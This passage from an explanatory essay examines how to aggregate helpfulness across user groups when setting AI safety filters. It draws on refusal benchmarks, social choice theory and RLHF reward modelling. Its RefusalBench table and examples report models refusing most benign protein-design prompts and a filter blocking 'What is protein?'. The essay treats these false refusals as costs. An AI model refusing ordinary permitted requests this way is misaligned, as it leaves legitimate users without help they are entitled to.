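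A fallback answer can also be much less useful than a normal one. On SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two percentages imply that about 32 of those 195 tasks succeeded (16%), compared with 28 of the 67 that Fable 5.1 handled alone (42%). The flagged tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the fallback hurt users.

Other testers treated fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted them in full and ranked Fable 5 first on its index with a score of 64.9, although the fallback was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported results both with and without the affected tasks. Fable 5 was one percentage point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the tasks it completed without the fallback, and two points behind on all tasks.

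In the invented example, a fallback matters most when only some users have one. If every failed request in every group gets a fallback answer worth a fraction f of a full answer, a group's level rises from h to h + f(1 − h). This shrinks all differences between levels by the same factor, so any ranking by weighted average stays the same. If instead only biologists have a fallback, worth half a full answer, then with equal group weights A scores 0.820, B 0.860 and C 0.838, and B replaces C as the top scorer.

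### Merging safety and helpfulness

A score that covers both dangerous and harmless requests has to weight each kind of error. The crudest choice is to report how often a model refuses and treat a higher rate as safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 models with 141 protein-design prompts, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task with different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds to a common human protein (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on the US list of dangerous agents (dual-use, meaning useful for both research and harm).

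The overall refusal rate averages the three versions, so refusing a benign prompt raises it as much as refusing a dual-use one. As an alternative, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign one would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0.

| Model | Overall refusals | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
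|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100.0% | 0.677 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |

Kimi ranks first by refusal rate but thirteenth by J. Grok has the best J but ranks seventh by refusal rate. Opus 4.7 refuses more than Opus 4.6, but nearly all of the extra refusals are of benign prompts. This is good evidence against ranking models by refusal rate, and it doesn't depend on small differences.

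But J contains value judgments of its own. It ignores borderline prompts and gives equal weight to a percentage point of benign refusals and a percentage point of dual-use answers. A more general score is

$$J_k = T - kF,$$

where T is the share of dual-use prompts refused, F is the share of benign prompts refused, and k is how much a point of false refusals matters relative to a point of missed danger. J is the case k = 1. On these figures, Grok leads only if k is above about 0.62. Below that Sonnet 4.6 leads, because Grok answers 18% of the dual-use prompts and Sonnet answers none. A large volume of legitimate traffic is a reason for a higher k, and the possibility of a catastrophe is a reason for a lower one. The test results can't settle the value of k.

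Whether refusing a dual-use prompt counts as a success is also debatable. These prompts describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin may be a step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated J a second way, replacing the dual-use prompts with 15 explicitly harmful requests. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.132 to 0.922, and the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.379 to 0.064. Gemini therefore looks excellent rather than poor to someone who thinks models should help biologists working on dangerous pathogens.

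J also counts partial answers as full ones. Gemini gave partial, hedged help on 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and such help may be worth much less than a full answer to an attacker or an honest researcher.

### Weights as incentives

Leaderboard scores can also steer developers away from what users need. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses the economic concept of utility to explain how. A leaderboard rewards an improvement only if it changes a model's rank, but a user may benefit from any improvement. Leaderboards also typically leave out a model's running costs and its fairness to different groups.

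Ranks can hide losses in the same way. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and later re-released it with a stricter cybersecurity filter. According to Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, the model's score on a software-engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, but it stayed in first place. The losses were in software work, while results for professional services hardly changed.

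If companies train towards a score, the best weights may differ from the values behind them. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) observe that uniform averaging treats every item as equally valuable, then work out the best weights in a model with two players. A benchmark designer publishes a vector v of item weights. A lab then chooses how much effort a to put into each way of improving its model, such as longer initial training or further training on worked examples.

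A matrix A records how much each kind of effort raises each item's score, and the effort costs $\tfrac12 a^\top C a$, so extra effort gets steadily more expensive. The lab wants a high published score at low cost, which leads it to choose $a^*=C^{-1}A^\top v$. That effort raises the item scores by $Mv$, where $M=AC^{-1}A^\top$. The designer wants the value of those gains to society, minus the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk the lab bears:

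$$w^\top M v-\tfrac12 v^\top M v-\tfrac r2 v^\top\Sigma v .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best weights,

$$v^*=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw .$$

- w is the value to society of a gain on each item.
- M is improvability. Its entries are large where cheap effort raises the scores.
- Σ is the noise in the scores, including chance differences between training runs.
- r is the lab's aversion to risk.

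For a single item with improvability x and noise s, the formula reduces to $v^*=xw/(x+rs)$. The best weight is w when there is no noise and half of w when x equals rs. The designer gives less weight to noisy items because a cautious lab will invest little in a gain that may not show up in the score.

Under this formula, if the items don't affect one another, a uniform average is best only when each item's value is proportional to $1+rs/x$. Society would have to care more about noisier items and items that are harder to improve, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

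Haupt and colleagues call w a normative object, and no measurement of models can supply it. For their audit they took it from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they want AI to take over or help with. A language model linked each test item to kinds of work. The audit, which covers a collection of standard benchmarks called OLMES, had four main results:

- Only 6% of the links, weighted by strength, went to activities where workers wanted both automation and assistance.
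- All 52 mathematics items in the welfare comparison were worse, on both counts, than at least one general-knowledge item.
- Further training on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve about half the items, so a uniform average would tend to draw effort towards that kind of training.
- Benchmarks with deliberately tempting wrong answers, such as HellaSwag, were noisier than most others.

The result about mathematics depends most on the choice of w. Science students or engineers might have valued the mathematics items highly. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their w leaves out students, scientific users, consumers and effects on safety. The cost and noise estimates come from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The audit ranks items on each ingredient separately and does not calculate v* for the whole collection.

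For false refusals, the choice of w may matter more than the rest of the formula. Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier suggests that refusals can be quite easy to reduce. If so, and if the noise is small, the best weights are close to w, and the designer must still decide whose requests matter most. Training on human ratings involves similar hidden weights (see "Should the setting with the largest total helpfulness win?").

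### The case for one number

A single score helps a buyer who has 20 models to compare and can't study hundreds of results. Artificial Analysis, announcing an update to its index in August 2026, called it a "synthesis metric" for developers. A single score also makes selective reporting harder if its formula is fixed in advance. If the operator in the invented example could publish whichever group's result it liked, it could advertise A with the figure for general users or C with the figure for biologists. B would never look best, because it isn't the best setting for any single group, even though it wins under a wide range of weights.

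The claim that single scores are comparable is weaker. Fable 5 ranked both second and 94th on the same questions, which shows that two scores are comparable only if the evaluators treated refusals the same way. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first with 64.9 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 first with 63 in August, but the two scores come from different versions of its index.

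Companies can still game a total score by choosing which benchmarks to enter, as Haupt and colleagues point out, and by training for the ones they enter. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) cites research suggesting that a model's standing on the Arena leaderboard may partly reflect adaptation to that platform. It also cites a review that found 42% of the questions in one widely used mathematics test invalid. A formula offers little protection if its author picks it after seeing the results, since equal group weights and population weights can each seem neutral.

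An evaluator can keep most of the benefits of a single score by publishing it with the group results, the weights and the rule for scoring refusals, all fixed before testing. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest also letting users set their own weights, so that each sees a different ranking, and recommend reporting results for the worst-off group. Personal rankings suit customers choosing among many models, but they are less useful to a company choosing one safety setting for all its users, because it has to settle on one set of weights.

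## Can one group's helpfulness be compared with another's?

The averages in the previous sections treat a gain of 0.1 as worth the same to a biologist as to a general user. To see how much depends on this, suppose that the only trustworthy information in the invented example is the order in which each group ranks the settings. Any other numbers in the same order would then describe the groups just as well, including the natural logarithms of the original scores. Taking logarithms changes nobody's preferences. General users still rank the settings A, B, C, D, and biologists still rank them C, D, B, A. But a different setting now has the highest population-weighted average:

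| Setting | Average of h | Average of ln h |
|---|---|---|
| A | **0.913** | −0.129 |
| B | 0.895 | **−0.115** |
| C | 0.830 | −0.187 |
| D | 0.700 | −0.357 |

An operator that knows only the rankings has no reason to prefer either column, so it can't tell which setting has the largest total. It lacks an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgment that one person's or group's level or gain is larger than another's. Different rules for combining helpfulness require different comparisons, and some require more than the usual data can provide.

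### What rankings alone can settle

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn people's rankings into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains the five conditions he set. Applied to safety settings, they are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a consistent ranking, never a cycle.
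- If everyone prefers one setting to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The order of any two settings depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with three or more settings, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting can produce cycles. If one group ranks three settings A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, avoids cycles but lets irrelevant options affect how the others rank. Suppose the three groups in the invented example have one vote each, with four points for a first place and one for a last. A gets 9 points, B and C get 8 each, and D gets 5. Removing D, which every group ranks below C, breaks the tie between B and C. With three points for a first place, B then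 beats C by 6 to 5.

Knowing how strongly each group prefers one setting to another doesn't help if those strengths can't be compared between groups, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three options, while Arrow's fourth condition lets the rule use only two at a time.

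Rankings can be enough if they are compatible with one another. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested this on benchmarks, treating metrics such as accuracy and speed as voters and AI models as the options. On formal logic questions, accuracy, speed and answer length ranked GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 in three orders that form a cycle. The researchers searched sets of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. Ranking models by their average place removed the cycles, but on one subject, adding a weak model, Llama 2, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

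Their way out is to drop Arrow's first condition, so that the rule has to work only for rankings with a certain structure. Any one of three structures allows majority voting to meet the other four conditions:

- **Single-peaked:** the models fit on a line where each metric has one best point and its ranking falls steadily on either side.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two parts, and every metric puts one part entirely above or entirely below the other.
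- **Near-consensus:** no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

The single-peaked and group-separable cases also require an odd number of voters.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from a general-knowledge benchmark. In 46.5% of them, at least one structure was present in all 57 subjects. Rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but for 33% of those that included speed or length. The guarantee is therefore most often available when the metrics nearly duplicate one another, leaving little disagreement to resolve. A consistent ranking can also exist without the guarantee. In another collection, only 4 of 80 datasets had one of the structures, but majority voting ranked the models consistently in 40.

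User groups may disagree more than accuracy metrics do, but the invented example happens to be single-peaked. With the settings in the order A, B, C, D, helpfulness peaks at A for general and second-language users and at C for biologists. Majority voting gives the consistent ranking A, B, C, D, whether each group or each user has a vote. The ranking would be the same if biologists' helpfulness under A were 0.59, or even zero, because votes don't measure how much anyone loses.

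### The comparisons each rule needs

Sen responded to Arrow by letting the rule use comparisons between people. The table below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004). The middle column lists changes to the scores that lose no real information. A rule is usable only if none of these changes can alter its ranking.

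| Comparisons available between people | Changes that lose no information | Rules this permits |
|---|---|---|
| None (rankings only) | Any change that keeps each person's own order | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
| Gains | Multiplying all scores by one positive number, and adding a separate constant for each person | Utilitarian sum |
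| Levels and gains | Multiplying all scores by one positive number, and adding one constant to all | Maximin, leximin, utilitarian sum |
| Levels, gains and ratios, with a meaningful zero | Multiplying all scores by one positive number | The same, plus power-function prioritarian rules |

The example shows the difference between comparing levels, as maximin does, and comparing gains, as the sum does. Maximin selects C on both the original scores and their logarithms, because applying the same order-preserving change to every group's scores doesn't change which group is worst off. If biologists also have a specialist tool at work that makes them 0.7 better off under every setting, A still has the highest sum, because every setting's total rises by 0.7. But maximin switches from C to A, because no group is below 0.90 under A.

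d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that comparable gains and comparable levels each lead to a particular rule. They assumed Arrow's fourth condition, the Pareto principle and equal treatment of all persons. If only gains are comparable, the utilitarian sum is the one rule left. If only levels are comparable, leximin is the one rule left, given two further conditions: people whom a choice doesn't affect must not influence it, and the rule must not simply favour the best-off. The utilitarian sum satisfies those two conditions as well, so the two rules differ only in the information they use.

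That result doesn't settle the dispute between the two rules for anyone who thinks both kinds of comparison are possible. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves thought that once a planner may compare people at all, it is natural to allow both. Even then, a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks levels of 10 and 10 for two people equal to 8 and 14. Shrinking or stretching the differences around 10 loses no information, so the rule must also rank 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, equal to 10 and 10. To treat severe inequality differently from mild inequality, a rule needs a fixed reference point, such as a meaningful zero.

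### Where zero is

A power-function prioritarian rule raises each level to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. The logarithm is the limiting case as the power approaches 0. Converting the average logarithm back to the original scale gives each setting's equally distributed equivalent,

$$\exp\Big(\sum_g p_g \ln h_g\Big),$$

where $p_g$ is group g's share of users. B leads with 0.891, against 0.879 for A.

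Zero on this scale stands for a user who never gets a useful answer. Now suppose that every blocked request goes to a weaker model whose answer is worth half a full one. Helpfulness becomes 0.5 + 0.5h, and the logarithmic rule returns to A:

| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.879 | **0.891** | 0.829 |
| 0.5 + 0.5h | **0.952** | 0.947 | 0.915 |

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count equally. On the original scale, moving from A to B triples the biologists' level, from 0.20 to 0.60. With the fallback, the move raises their level by only a third, from 0.60 to 0.80, which no longer offsets everyone else's losses. A much worse fallback would also put A first, provided a fallback answer was worth more than about 0.19 of a full one. The fallback doesn't change which option is best under the utilitarian sum or maximin.

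Blackorby and Bossert describe another prioritarian family, the Kolm–Pollak rules, which rank settings by the sum of $-e^{-\gamma h}$, with a larger γ giving more weight to low levels. Adding the same amount to everyone's level never changes the ranking, so these rules don't need a fixed zero, but they do depend on the size of the unit. The fallback halves every difference between levels, and with γ = 2 this changes the winner from B to A.

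The right zero depends on what the rule is meant to count. Refused users can often get help elsewhere, so few are left with nothing. If the rule is about people's lives as a whole, a biologist with a badly restricted chatbot may still be doing very well. When everyone starts from a similar, high level of well-being, differences in helpfulness are small by comparison, and a prioritarian rule ranks the settings almost exactly as the utilitarian sum does.

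### What the usual measures deliver

The share of requests answered has a clear zero, so a group at 0.60 gets answers three times as often as one at 0.20. But like the refusal counts in earlier sections, this share doesn't measure how much each user loses from a refusal. A patient asking whether two medicines are dangerous together may lose far more than a hobbyist asking how chemists discovered them.

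Suppose an answer is worth s times as much to a biologist as to anyone else. The utilitarian sum is then highest for A if s is below 1.9, for B if s is between 1.9 and about 9.7, and for C if s is higher. Voting has a similar problem when people's stakes differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brighouse and Fleurbaey's (2010) result that total utility is highest in such cases if votes are weighted in proportion to each person's stake.

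The logarithmic rule can't take the stakes into account. Since ln(sh) = ln s + ln h, a higher s adds the same amount to every setting's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. An operator might adopt this rule out of concern for badly served patients without realizing that it gives no weight to how much their answers matter.

Other common measures have different gaps:

- **Win rates** record how often users prefer one reply to another. A biologist who gets an answer instead of a refusal counts as one win, and so does a general user who slightly prefers the wording. A model's average win rate also depends on which rivals are in the test, and it ranks models exactly as the Borda count does.
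- **Ratings** can escape Arrow's result. Ranking options by their median grade meets his conditions, adapted to grades, and Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But if people may have very different standards for awarding a grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of the theorem applies.
- **Willingness to pay** has a zero and a common unit, but it depends on income. A rich hobbyist may offer more for an answer than a poor patient can. Economists can build comparable welfare scores from money, but Roberts notes that this involves some conjecture about how income relates to welfare.
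- **Time saved** is easy to compare between people, but an hour may matter more to one user than to another. The measure also works badly for someone who could not have found the answer any other way.

One attempt at a common scale gives each group's best setting a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. In the example, the general users' range of 0.26 and the biologists' range of 0.55 both become 1, and A's lead over B in the population-weighted average grows from 0.018 to 0.117. The philosophical objection concerns expensive tastes. On such a scale, someone content with cheap food is no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

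### Groups or individual people

A group average can hide large differences between members. Suppose B raises the biologists' average from 0.20 to 0.60 by answering everything ecologists ask, while microbiologists, who make up half the group, stay at 0.20. The utilitarian sum doesn't change. But if the logarithmic rule counts the two halves separately, A narrowly overtakes B, by 0.879 to 0.878. Maximin ranks the two settings equal, because the worst-off people are at 0.20 under both.

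Treating groups as voters requires a single ranking of the settings for each group. Members of a group may rank them differently, and Arrow's theorem also applies to combining their rankings into one.

Counting individuals avoids these problems but needs data that operators rarely have. Most people send too few requests to show how well a system serves them. If every request has a 10% chance of a false refusal, 41% of users who send five requests will meet at least one, so users' records will look unequal even though everyone faced the same risk. The logarithm makes this worse because a user whose only request was blocked has a level of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so that one user would outweigh everybody else. List (2013), in *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, states the corresponding condition that power-function rules require positive levels of welfare.

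A reasonable compromise is to use small groups of people with similar requests to estimate how much helpfulness each member can expect, then apply the aggregation rule to the members instead of the groups. Splitting general users into students and office workers who receive identical service would then no longer change which operating point wins, as it did when every group counted equally.

### Are these comparisons only value judgments?

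The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and that an economist who makes such a comparison is expressing a value judgment. Arrow similarly wrote that "it seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's.

*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), a published lecture, links restrictions on comparing people's welfare to logical positivism, a 1920s philosophy which held that only statements verifiable by observation have meaning. The lecture criticises the use of this philosophy in welfare economics as unreflective and harmful. d'Aspremont and Gevers call banning such comparisons "potentially quite dangerous" for equity, because under their version of Arrow's conditions the only rule left is a dictatorship.

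Even if Robbins was right that comparisons between groups are value judgments, an operator still has to choose a setting. An operator that chooses A over B because A has the larger total assumes that an answer is worth less than 1.9 times as much to a biologist as to other users. It could avoid stating a figure by holding a vote or keeping the default, but biologists would bear the same loss if the result was A. Refusing to compare the groups therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, but this is not evidence that any particular value of s is correct.

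The operator may not need an exact value of s. Sen proposed ranking two options only when every plausible comparison gives the same result. In his example, most people would readily accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. If everyone involved puts s between 2 and 9, the utilitarian sum selects B throughout that range. If their estimates run from 1 to 5, they rule out C and D but don't settle the choice between A and B. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) develops a mathematical model of such incomplete comparisons.

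Merging several people's comparisons into one is harder. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved that under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and gains, the merged result must follow one person's view entirely. If ratios are also meaningful, the views can be combined by raising each person's figures to a power and multiplying them together. A panel advising the operator would therefore need to agree on what zero means before it could combine its members' opinions this way.

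## Should the setting with the largest total helpfulness win?

The utilitarian sum selects A, whose population-weighted average of 0.913 narrowly beats B's 0.895, even though A leaves biologists at 0.20.

If 1,000 users send one legitimate request each, moving from A to B gives the 50 biologists 20 more useful answers and the other 950 users 38 fewer. The rule counts every answer equally, so A has the larger total by 18 answers. The total doesn't reflect that the losses are spread thinly across people who are already well served, while the gains go to 50 people who had only ten useful answers between them. It does depend heavily on the size of the group. For B to have the larger total, an answer would have to be worth more than 1.9 times as much to a biologist as to anyone else if biologists are 5% of users, and about 20 times as much if they are 0.5%.

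### From a total to a threshold

The same rule can set a classifier's threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, b the benefit of answering it if it is legitimate, and L the loss from answering it if it is harmful. Answering brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)b and an expected loss of pL. The total is therefore highest if the system blocks a request whenever

$$pL>(1-p)\,b,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{b}{b+L}.$$

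Suppose L is 999 times the benefit of an ordinary answer. For an ordinary request, with b = 1, the threshold is 0.001, so the system should block anything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. For a request worth ten times as much, the threshold is 10/1,009, or about 0.01. Even if the goal is only to maximize a sum, without regard to fairness, the system should therefore accept more risk for more valuable requests, such as a patient's question about a drug interaction, than for trivia questions.

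L is the extra damage that the answer makes possible, which can be much smaller than the damage an attacker hopes to do. At launch, Claude Fable 5's filter caught the question "What is protein?" The answer is in school textbooks, so L is close to zero and the system should answer no matter who asks. For detailed instructions on modifying a pathogen, L might be a million. The system should then block at a probability of about one in 100,000, even if an honest researcher would value the answer at ten times the ordinary benefit.

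The best filter is stricter when blocked requests fall back to a weaker model. If the weaker model's answer is worth a fraction f of the full answer to an honest user and nothing to an attacker, a blocked honest user loses only (1 − f)b. With f = 0.5, the threshold for an ordinary request falls from 0.001 to 0.0005.

The formula is hard to use because p has to be a real probability. A classifier score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of such requests are harmful, and the true share may be far lower because attackers are rare. That share also depends on who is asking, which is the argument for giving verified users looser thresholds (see "Can different users be given different operating points?"). Nobody knows L precisely either. A company can cap expected harm instead of choosing a value for L, but if it ends up blocking ordinary requests at p = 0.001, it is acting as though L were 999.

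### Harsanyi's two arguments

For a long time, utilitarians said little about why we should add up people's welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, write that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for summing in the 1950s.

The first asks what an impartial observer would choose. The observer ranks the settings without knowing which user they will turn out to be, with an equal chance of being each one. If there are n users and the observer maximises expected utility, as decision theory says a rational person should, the value of a setting is

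$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i .$$

Such an observer has an 80% chance of being a general user, a 15% chance of writing in a second language and a 5% chance of being a biologist, and expects 0.913 from A. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) thought that equal weights needed no further ethical premise. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the equal chances already supply the equal weights. John Rawls later used a similar veil of ignorance to defend maximin, and "Should the worst-served group decide?" discusses his version.

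The second argument, the aggregation theorem, does without an observer. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on chance, for a fixed population. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises in terms of which lotteries are better:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
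- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms guarantee that numbers exist whose probability-weighted average reproduces the ranking. Economists call them von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the two founders of game theory. Write $U_i$ for person i's expected utility from a lottery and W for its overall value. By the third premise, two lotteries that are equally good for every person are equally good overall, so W can depend only on the list of individual values:

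$$W=F(U_1,\dots,U_n).$$

Now mix two lotteries by tossing a coin between them. Each person's expected utility from the mixture lies halfway between the two originals, and by the second premise so does W. The same holds for any other odds, so F must turn averages into averages. Only a function without curvature does that:

$$W=c+\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,U_i .$$

The last part of the third premise allows every weight $a_i$ to be positive.

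An example shows the problem with a curved function. Two people can either get 0.45 each for certain or toss a coin for a single prize of 1, with nothing for the loser. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both prefer it. A rule that adds the square roots of the final levels scores the toss at 1 and the certain option at 1.34, so it selects the option neither person prefers. A rule that adds the square roots of the expected levels selects the toss, but it also ranks the toss above either of its possible results, which breaks the second premise.

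### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem yields a weighted sum but doesn't fix the weights, a criticism Greaves accepts. In the invented example, A, B or C can have the largest sum depending on the weight given to biologists' answers, so the theorem excludes only D, which the Pareto principle already excluded. Later versions reach equal weights by adding an axiom that all persons count alike, but someone must still say which gains are equal in size. The section "Can one group's helpfulness be compared with another's?" discusses this problem.

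The theorem also requires utilities that describe preferences over lotteries. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models, uses the theorem to justify adding users' utilities, then notes that its own utilities describe definite outcomes, not lotteries. The share of requests answered has the same defect. A biologist may well prefer a guaranteed 0.60 to a coin toss between 0.20 and 1.00, although both average 0.60. If every user's choices among such gambles fitted the logarithm of h, Harsanyi's argument would support adding logarithms, and B would win.

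Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, also objected that the theorem does not prove that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure well-being, which is what utilitarians want to maximise. Suppose users choose among gambles as if maximising ln h, but each extra answer in fact does them the same amount of good. B is then the choice under the theorem, although A gives the larger total well-being. Harsanyi replied that using these utilities for every social choice while refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

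Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" was not precise enough to settle whether one gain was twice another, so Harsanyi could hardly have confused it with something else. On this view the dispute is only about words. An operator faces a more basic problem, because it usually has neither kind of number, only a count of requests answered.

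The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose a company can safely relax its filter for virologists or for toxicologists, but not for both, and the two groups are the same size and gain equally. The expected total is the same whether the company chooses the virologists outright or tosses a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both groups a fair chance. One reply is to count fair treatment as part of each person's outcome, which saves the premise but makes it less informative, since almost any preference could then satisfy it. Another is that once the coin has landed, the losers could ask for a new toss on the same grounds. Harsanyi, in the title of his 1975 reply, asked whether welfare economists had "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Diamond's intuition is hard to dismiss, but it helps little in choosing between A and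 B, where the gains and losses differ in size.

The third premise is open to doubt when people hold mistaken beliefs. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that individuals are authorities on their own tastes but not on matters of fact. If all users favoured a looser filter because they underestimated the chance of an attack, their agreement would be a poor reason to loosen it.

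### Losses and gains in different lives

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), object to adding up benefits across people. A single person can sensibly accept a dull morning for the sake of a good afternoon. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society and so fails to take the distinction between persons seriously. Nozick added that no larger social being enjoys the net gain, because there are only different people with their own lives. Under A, a biologist whose question about antivenom goes unanswered gains nothing when someone else's holiday plans go smoothly.

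Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the aggregation theorem starts from separate people, each with their own ranking, and reaches the sum without merging them. B also makes some people worse off for the benefit of others, and it does this to 19 times as many people as A does. The objection therefore can't settle the choice without a way to decide which losses are unacceptable. One option is to compare losses person by person, since a biologist loses ten times as much under A as anyone else loses under B. Nozick's own theory probably wouldn't help the biologists. He wanted to protect people's right not to be used for others' benefit, and few libertarians would say that a biologist has a right to an answer from a private company.

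### Does preference training maximise the sum?

Companies rarely calculate a sum over users before deciding what a model should refuse. Much of the model's behaviour comes from preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to write replies that get a high predicted score. The usual reward model gives each reply y a score r(y) and assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

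$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

This assumes that everyone shares one set of scores apart from random noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what happens when annotators have different preferences and the reward model doesn't know who made which choice. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores it can assign, the model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the alternatives.

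*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reply has a higher score exactly when it wins more often. At the best fit, the derivative of the error with respect to each score is zero, which happens only when a reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Because the predicted rate always rises with the score, ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

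The response that most users prefer can do less good overall than the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for American school leavers, most of them well off. The well-off majority would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a scholarship for low-income students, while the few poorer students need the information badly. Telling students about the grant has the higher average utility, but it loses most comparisons, so training discourages it.

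The safety example works the same way. If users vote on the settings without error, A wins 95% of its comparisons and B wins 65%. This is true even if an answer is worth five times as much to biologists, which gives B the largest utilitarian sum.

The Borda count and the sum agree in some cases, such as when disagreement has the same random pattern for every reply. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They add that giving less weight to intense preferences can be good, since deferring to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

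Their experiment shows that pooled training can set a safety operating point by accident. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half reward harmlessness, and trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

| Training data | Harmful reply preferred | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
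|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The third row is a compromise that nobody chose explicitly. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply and used a value near the bottom of that range. A reply that rates well under only one of the two standards therefore gets a low score. Harmful replies won about half as often with this method, with little loss of agreement on helpfulness.

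Real pipelines can depart further from the sum. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the annotators' choices to a majority label. This produces the Copeland rule, which scores a reply by how many rivals it beats by majority and ignores the margins. They also describe a proof that a reward model with a restricted form can rank one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This violates the Pareto principle, which the utilitarian sum always satisfies.

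### How much average helpfulness can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the gap between preference training and the utilitarian optimum. An alignment method's distortion is

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method achieves}}$$

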